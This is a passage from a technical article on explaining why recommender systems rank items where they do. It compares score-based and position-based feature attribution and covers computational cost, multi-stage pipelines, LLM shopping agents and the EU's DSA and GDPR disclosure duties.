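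Cao and colleagues didn't test any rank-based attribution, and adding a simple one to the same test might not reveal much. An explainer that replaced one feature at a time with its median and chose the three whose replacement lowered the item's position most would choose the same features as one that used the loss of score, except where positions tied. Distinguishing the two would require several reference values per feature. The test should also measure how far individual items move, because a feature can move an item a long way without making the list any better or worse at predicting purchases.

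### Splitting the margin between two items

Score-based attribution can also directly explain why one item ranks above another, by dividing the difference between their scores, called the margin, among the features. Item d0 has a margin of 0.25 over d1, to which x0 contributes 0.10, x1 0.15 and x2 nothing.

Ter Hoeve and colleagues reject pairwise comparisons for much the same reasons they reject explanations of single scores. But explaining the margin identifies x1 for d0, as LISTEN does, and correctly leaves out x2. Unlike LISTEN, it also gives x0 some credit for contributing to the lead.

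According to *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022), an explainer can also subtract one item's Shapley values from another's if a single score determines every preference. The paper warns that real preferences rarely fit this pattern. For example, people might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. This is a serious problem for explaining people's preferences, but it doesn't affect a recommender that sorts by score, because its list always has a single order.

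Luo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Vocabulary Is Already Here*, apply the idea to a recommender that has no hand-made features. Their system describes each item with a short code made of features from a language model, many of which have readable labels such as "red". It predicts the code of the item that the user will want next, along with the relative strength of each feature in it. An item's score depends on how probable its code is and how well its strengths match the prediction. Both parts are sums over the features in the code, so the margin is too:

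margin = Σ [feature's contribution to item 1 − feature's contribution to item 2], summed over all features

A feature that isn't in an item's code contributes zero to that item's score. In one example, a box of LEGO bricks ranks above construction accessories from the toy maker Bruder, with a score 0.2897 higher. The probabilities of the features contribute 0.2993 in favour of LEGO, and their strengths contribute 0.0096 against it. A LEGO-related feature in the first place of the code favours the bricks, but the features in the second place favour Bruder.

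This explanation is exact, but because it doesn't require rerunning the model with altered inputs, it doesn't show what would happen if a feature changed. Luo and colleagues tested that separately by strengthening a feature related to ammunition in the histories of 332 users. The share of top-ten recommendations with that feature rose by 1.4 percentage points more than it did after similar changes to other features. The effect varied between features and with the size of the change, so a feature's contribution to a margin may not reliably predict how much changing it would alter the list.

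A margin also covers only one pair of articles, so someone has to choose the rival. The article in 25th place is the obvious rival when explaining why another just missed the top 25, but there is no obvious rival when explaining why an article is 40th.

### What score attribution does better

#### Speed

Score-based attribution is usually faster because it doesn't have to find the item's place in the list. Pliatsika and colleagues measured how long ShaRP took to compute exact Shapley values for one item.

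| Ranking | Items | Seconds for score | Seconds for position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis players | 86 | 0.004 | 0.026 |
| CSRankings | 189 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Synthetic data | 2,000 | 0.002 | 0.126 |
| Alaska census | 3,546 | 1,961 | 1,957 |

For the first three rankings, explaining positions took roughly 6 to 60 times as long as explaining scores. For the Alaska census data, there was almost no difference because running the model took nearly all the time. For the much larger Texas census data, a quick approximation took 0.93 seconds per person to explain the score and 10.98 seconds to explain the position.

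Much of this extra computation is avoidable. ShaRP compares the altered item with the whole list each time. An explainer could instead sort the other items' scores once and find each new position by binary search, which takes about 17 comparisons for the Texas data.

#### Exact formulas and smooth changes

For some models, a formula gives the Shapley values for the score without sampling. If the score is a weighted sum, the value for each feature is

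φ(j) = weight × (actual value − average reference value)

TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to avoid trying every set of features. This shortcut doesn't carry over to an item's position, which also depends on the other items' scores.

Gradient-based methods have a more basic problem with position. A neural network's score usually changes smoothly as an item's features change, but the item's position changes only in jumps. The gradient of position is zero between jumps, so integrated gradients would give every feature an attribution of zero.

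The jumps also make rank-based attribution sensitive to small changes in rivals' scores. Setting d0's x0 to zero lowers d0's score by 0.20 to 0.80, which keeps it in first place ahead of d1 at 0.75. If d1 scored 0.81 instead, the same substitution would move d0 to second. The rank-based importance of x0 would then be one place instead of zero, while its score-based importance would still be 0.20.

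#### When the item doesn't move

If d1 dropped out of the list, all of d0's features would have a rank-based importance of zero. The score losses would still be 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20, which shows a developer how each feature contributes to d0's lead. Score losses are useful for the same reason when a ranker combines dozens of small signals.

Because LISTEN always returns three features, it sometimes has to choose among features whose changes leave the item's position the same, and its published pseudocode gives no meaningful way to choose. An explainer could break these ties by comparing how much each change lowers the item's score. With one reference value per feature and a pointwise scorer, this would never contradict the order based on position.

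## Where the approach suits a working recommender

Blendle's ranker was nearly ideal for this method because its nine features were readable and uncorrelated, and the explainer could rerun the ranker on every candidate. Most large recommenders lack at least one of these advantages.

### Conditions that make it work

The method works best when a ranker has few features and each has a meaningful name. Nobody can act on an explanation that refers only to "input 47". With many features, Shapley values take a lot of computation, and changing a single feature rarely moves an item. Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *FORTE* that Pinterest runs hundreds of models, each with tens to thousands of features.

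The features should also be only weakly correlated, because correlated features carry much of the same information. *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (2026) describes an online shop's ranker that uses readable features such as price, brand and availability, along with measures of customer behaviour over periods such as the last 7, 14 and 30 days. A click from yesterday counts in all three periods, so if an explainer changes only the 7-day count, the other two preserve much of the signal. The change could also give a product more clicks in the last week than in the last month, which is impossible. Copying all three counts together from another product avoids both problems.

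Model calls should be cheap because the explainer makes thousands of them.

The candidate set must stay the same while the explainer works. On a news site, new articles may arrive between the reader's visit and the explanation, and an article may then drop three places for reasons unrelated to the changed feature. The operator should therefore save the candidates, their feature values and the model version for any list it may have to explain. Before changing any features, the operator can check the saved data by ranking the candidates again. If the result differs from the list the reader saw, the explanation will apply to a different list.

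Finally, the explainer needs the order shown to users. If another program rearranges the list after scoring, an explanation of the order by score describes a different list from the one users saw.

### What one list costs

Suppose a ranker has 500 candidates and nine features, and the explainer tries 20 values for each feature. It has to score this many altered items:

500 × 9 × 20 = 90,000

Ter Hoeve and colleagues give LISTEN's time complexity as O(dnm), where d is the number of documents, n the number of features and m the number of values tried for each feature. Each re-ranking of the list counts as one step in this formula. If each re-ranking rescores all 500 candidates, the total is 45 million scorings.

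With a pointwise scorer, nearly all of that work is unnecessary. The explainer can score and sort the candidates once, then compute one new score for each altered item and find its place by binary search. The search compares the new score with the one in the middle of the list, discards the half where the item can't belong, and repeats. With 499 rivals, this takes at most nine comparisons. The table shows the difference for a model that takes 0.1 milliseconds to score an item.

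| Procedure | Scorings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore the whole list after each change | 45,000,000 | 75 minutes |
| Score only the altered item | 90,500 | 9 seconds |
| Score only the altered item, and explain only the top 25 | 5,000 | 0.5 seconds |

The last two rows include the 500 original scores, which the explainer needs even if it explains only 25 articles.

Binary search also makes Shapley values practical to compute for a ranker this small. Nine features form 512 sets, so with 20 reference items the explainer scores at most 10,240 altered copies of each article, which takes about a second. With 20 features, it would score about 21 million copies, which would take 35 minutes per article.

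#### When binary search gives the wrong place

The shortcut works only if changing one item leaves all the other scores alone. Arun and colleagues list several kinds of model that break this condition:

- models that adjust their inputs using statistics from the current batch of items
- models that score or normalise the whole list jointly
- models with attention between candidates, which lets each item's score draw on the others
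- graph networks in which a change to one item alters its neighbours' scores

For these models, the explainer has to rescore the list after each change. The exception is a model whose last step only rescales all the scores together (joint normalisation). This keeps the scores in the same order, so binary search still works on the scores from before that step.

Features that describe the reader cause a different problem. LISTEN changes "topic followed by user" for one article at a time, as if the reader could follow a topic for one article but not for the others about it. This shows how the ranker uses the feature. To find out what would happen if the reader unfollowed the topic, the explainer must change the feature for every article on it. If 60 of the 500 candidates are on that topic, this takes 60 new scores and a new sort. The article may fall less than when the feature is changed for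 it alone, because the articles ranked near it may be on the same topic and fall too.

### Systems with several stages

An item's features can affect whether it becomes a candidate as well as where it ranks. In the shop's system, several retrieval channels propose products, and the final ranker, a set of decision trees, uses each channel's score as a feature. If an explainer changes a product's category only in the ranker's input, the channel scores stay the same, even though the new category might have changed them.

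An explainer can therefore run two tests. It can change the category only in the ranker's input, which shows how the ranker uses the category, or change it in the product's record and rerun every stage, which shows what would happen to the product. In the second test, the product may drop out before ranking and so have no position, which the explainer should report separately.

The operator can explain why a product was absent by adding it to the candidate set by hand and ranking the list. A product that ranks tenth was absent because retrieval missed it, while one that ranks 400th would not have reached the user even if retrieval had included it.

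#### Diversity rules and editors' choices

Rules that a system applies after scoring can turn a small change in a post's score into a large one. Suppose a system halves the score of an author's second-best post. The table shows four posts, including A and B by the same author, before and after a substitution that lowers A's score by 0.05.

| Post | Model's score before | Final score before | Position before | Model's score after | Final score after | Position after |
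|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 4 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.39 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3 |

Post A falls from first to fourth because it has become its author's second-best post. Binary search would wrongly leave A first if it used the stored final scores, or put it second if it used the model's scores. The explainer can still reuse the rivals' model scores, but it must apply the rule again after each change. This usually takes little computation, since the rules are much simpler than the model.

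The rule itself can also be changed. Switching off the penalty for repeated authors moves B from fourth to second, so the penalty, rather than any feature of the post, is the main reason for B's low position.

If an editor has fixed an article's place, no change to its features will move it. Every feature then correctly gets an importance of zero, and the right explanation is that an editor chose the article.

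### Recommenders without named features

Many rankers represent items by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model has learned. A single number usually has no readable meaning. An explainer can replace the whole embedding with another item's, which shows how much the ranker relies on the embedding but not which property of the item mattered. To test a particular property, it can edit the item's text or pictures, compute a new embedding, and rank again.

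Some systems without named inputs have named intermediate results, such as the fifteen action probabilities that X's network predicts. An explainer could treat these probabilities as features and replace a post's predicted chance of a reply with another candidate's. It could then show the user that the post ranks high because its predicted chance of a reply is high, but not why that chance is high. The probabilities are likely correlated because people often like the posts they reply to, so the explainer should also replace them in groups.

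For recommenders that work from a user's history, the main option is to delete or edit past interactions. An explainer that works well on one recommender may also work well on similar ones. Nguyen and colleagues used Amazon data to test explainers on three recommenders based on graphs of users and items. GREASE and CLEAR consistently came first and second at removing an item from the top-k.

Generative recommenders can also have readable parts, such as the labelled features in the item codes of Luo and colleagues, which an explainer can strengthen or weaken in the user's history. This helps explain a ranking only if the labels are accurate. Luo and colleagues found that 77 of the 78 training items with the ammunition feature in a four-part code matched a list of hunting and shooting words. That is good evidence that one label is accurate, but the vocabulary has 24,576 features.

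#### Products shown to a language model

A language model that recommends products may have no table of features, but an experimenter can still edit the prices, ratings and brands it reads. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) used this approach with AI shopping agents that chose among eight products on a mock shopping page. In 500 random scenarios for each product category, the researchers shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". They made the changes large enough to affect the agents' choices but small enough to keep the products realistic.

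*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) covers 17 language models and more than 80,000 trials. A higher rating made 14 of the models 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product. Price also had a strong effect, but it was weaker when the products' ratings differed. The importance of price therefore depends on the other information the model is given, which is a reason to change attributes together as well as one at a time.

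In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), rating, price and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in a language model's rankings over 14,395 trials. The order in which products were listed in the input explained 6.5%, and brand explained 1.2%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each attribute, just as a feature's importance depends on the reference values. Brand worked as a tiebreaker for products of medium quality but made no difference when a product was clearly good or clearly bad. This interaction between brand and quality explained 1.9% of the variation, more than brand did alone.

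An explainer for a recommender that uses a language model can't use binary search, because the model reads all the products together. It also has to shuffle the input order and average the results, or it may mistake an effect of the order for an effect of an attribute. For eight products with three attributes, five values for each attribute and ten input orders, that means running the language model 1,200 times. This is practical for testing a model before release, but it is a lot of computation to repeat for every user's list.

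### FORTE: finding features to retire

Arun and colleagues designed FORTE to find features that Pinterest could remove from its models. Teams add features more easily than they remove them, because a removal requires retraining the model and testing it on users, and there is little room for such tests. FORTE narrows down the candidates in four steps:

1. Each day, measure every feature's importance in the current model by shuffling its values among recorded cases, as permutation importance does, or by replacing them with a blank value.
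2. Combine features that consistently matter little into candidate groups, and perturb each group as a whole.
3. Retrain the model without a group, and compare it with the current model on live users for several weeks.
4. Once no model uses a feature, delete it from the company's data.

The first step used to require a separate run for each feature. FORTE loads each batch of data once and keeps both an original and a perturbed copy in memory, so each test only selects which copy to use for each column. With three million cases, an extra test takes 41 seconds instead of 45 minutes, and 300 tests together run 54 times as fast as before.

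Pinterest has used FORTE to remove features from two large models.

| Model | Features removed | Trainable parameters | Items served per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search relevance | 48 of 111 | −2.3% | +2.0% |
| Pin Ranker | 8 | −29.9% | +19.8% to +25.5% |

For search relevance, Arun and colleagues tried removing 32, 48 or 59 features. All three versions looked harmless in tests on recorded data, but the version without 59 features worsened a secondary measure for live users. Perturbation therefore helped in choosing what to test, but live testing was still necessary.

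#### Why single-feature tests misled

The clearest reason for caution about perturbing features one at a time comes from a test of 189 feature groups in the Pin Ranker. Arun and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. They first tested predictions of closeups, when a user opens a pin to look at it. Shuffling any single group never reduced the AUC and usually raised it slightly.

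The individual gains added up to 6.554%, but shuffling all 189 groups together raised the AUC by only 3.084%. The gain peaked at 3.899% after 64 groups and then shrank, which suggests that the model relied on some of the later groups once it had lost the earlier ones. For clickthrough predictions, the individual effects added up to a loss of 10.698%, but the joint effect was a gain of 1.996%.

Arun and colleagues also estimated each group's Shapley value from 20 random orders. The total was precise, at 3.079% with a standard error of 0.008%, but its division among the groups was not. Of the 176 groups with a positive score when shuffled alone, only 53 had a positive effect in all 20 orders. ShaRP's fidelity measure checks only the total, so it can't show whether the division is reliable.

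Like permutation importance, FORTE measures how well a model predicts over a whole dataset, not where it ranks one item. Shuffling a feature can reorder many lists without changing the AUC, if it corrects as many pairs as it puts in the wrong order. FORTE can therefore show that a feature is probably safe to remove, but it can't explain why a particular pin is ranked third.

The difference also affects how many substitutions are needed. With about 150,000 cases, a single shuffle ranked the features almost the same way as the average of nine other shuffles, with correlations of 0.907 to 0.959, because random variation largely cancels out over that many cases. An explanation of one item has only one case, so it needs many reference values.

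### Reasons for developers and readers

A developer investigating one strange list should change the item's features both singly and together, and check how each stage changes the item's position. A decision about the whole model requires a measure over many cases. Arun and colleagues describe how Pinterest redesigned a ranker because it relied too heavily on users' past engagement. FORTE showed that the new version relied more on features such as a pin's content, as the engineers had intended.

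Changing one feature at a time is often enough for explanations meant for readers. If an article would have missed the list had the reader not followed its topic, then following the topic is a true and useful reason, provided the explainer changed that feature for every article on the topic. If no single change moves the article, the service should give a reason that combines several features, or give none, instead of naming whichever feature comes first. It can also compute reasons only when a reader asks, since Blendle's readers looked at few of them.

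### Advice to suppliers

A feature can strongly influence a recommender without being useful to an item's supplier. *Why didn't more people see it?* (2026) explains how often recommenders show each item across all users by fitting a simpler model to the output of three recommenders. For films, the strongest influence was neighbourhood density (roughly how many close neighbours an item has in the data) in two of the recommenders and popularity in the third. Suppliers can't change either directly because they control only the properties of the item itself. The platform can, by re-ranking the list or redesigning the algorithm.

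Even when a supplier can change a feature, doing so may not have the predicted effect. Adding pictures to an article could raise its position at first. But if the ranker learned to favour pictures because carefully made articles tend to have more of them, readers may not like the article any better. They could then click on it less than the ranker predicted, and the article could fall again. To learn what adding pictures does in practice, the operator would have to run an experiment with real articles and readers.

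Advice based on one list holds only while the other suppliers do nothing, and they can follow the same advice. In the three-item example, if d2's supplier raises x1 from 0 to 0.7, d2 scores 0.76 and moves into second place, ahead of d1 at 0.75. If d1's supplier then raises x1 from 0.5 to 0.7, d1 scores 0.81 and d2 is last again.

Precise advice also makes the ranking easier to game. A supplier who knows that d2 needs an x1 above 2/3 knows exactly how much to fake. The risk is greatest for features that are easy to manipulate, such as keywords or purchased reviews. Sellers have a strong reason to try, because ratings have large effects on AI shopping agents. An operator can reduce the risk by naming the features that matter without giving thresholds, and by recommending only changes that also benefit users. However, withholding thresholds makes the advice vaguer for honest suppliers.

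A 2019 EU regulation on fairness for businesses that sell through online services requires some disclosure to suppliers. European Commission guidelines summarise its requirements as setting out the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. This information describes the ranking in general and doesn't advise a supplier about a particular product.

### Audits and the Digital Services Act

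The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists as in force, has similar rules for informing users. Article 27, as published by the Council of the European Union (2022), requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain and intelligible language. The description must cover at least the most significant criteria for what the system suggests and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance. It must also cover any options users have to change or influence these parameters.

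Article 27 of the DSA doesn't require platforms to give a reason for each recommended item. According to *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, the disclosure doesn't have to include every parameter, and the duty doesn't apply to search engines. The DSA is stricter about advertisements. Article 26 requires platforms to give users, with each advertisement, meaningful information about the main parameters that determined who would see it.

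Explanations of individual items therefore don't satisfy Article 27 alone, but they can provide evidence for the general description. A platform could measure how far changing each feature moves items in a large sample of lists, and use the results to decide which criteria are most significant. The measurements should also cover the retrieval stage, since Article 27 covers what the system suggests, not just how it sorts the candidates.

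Platforms differ in what they count as a main parameter. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares the first independent audits, which the DSA requires of very large platforms every year. TikTok defined main parameters as "broad categories of signals", while Snap defined them as the primary factors that determine its systems' output. A feature attribution can test a statement about the main factors, but there is much less to test if the platform names only broad categories such as user information and content information.

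Google's auditor compared recommendations before and after changing a user's settings, which is a form of perturbation, while other auditors relied more on documents or code. X's auditor cut back its planned tests because the necessary experts were unavailable. It also noted that the reasons for the parameters' relative importance might change. If they do, a platform would have to repeat its measurements as the model changes.

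Under Article 38, very large platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. An auditor could measure the combined effect of the user's profile by comparing an item's position in the two versions, without changing dozens of personal features separately. The comparison is fair only if both versions start from the same candidates and otherwise rank them in the same way.

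Regulators can ask for more than the public description, because Article 40 requires very large platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommender systems on request. Perturbation results for individual items would be useful evidence, especially if the regulator chose the items and the substitutions.

The method doesn't suit every investigation. In February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act* announced proceedings that cover, among other things, a lack of transparency in Shein's recommender systems. Testing how product features affect positions could help check what Shein discloses. But the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns a "rabbit hole effect", which develops over many lists. Investigating that effect requires changing what a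 simulated user watches and following the recommendations over time, because every video's position in a single list could have an innocent explanation.

Data protection law may create a stronger case for explaining single items. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. The European Data Protection Board, which advises on how to apply the GDPR, says in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that showing someone specific content through a recommender could count as such a decision, notably if it can have serious consequences. A ranking of job candidates seems more likely to qualify than a list of news articles. A rejected candidate would need to know what determined their own place rather than which parameters usually matter most.
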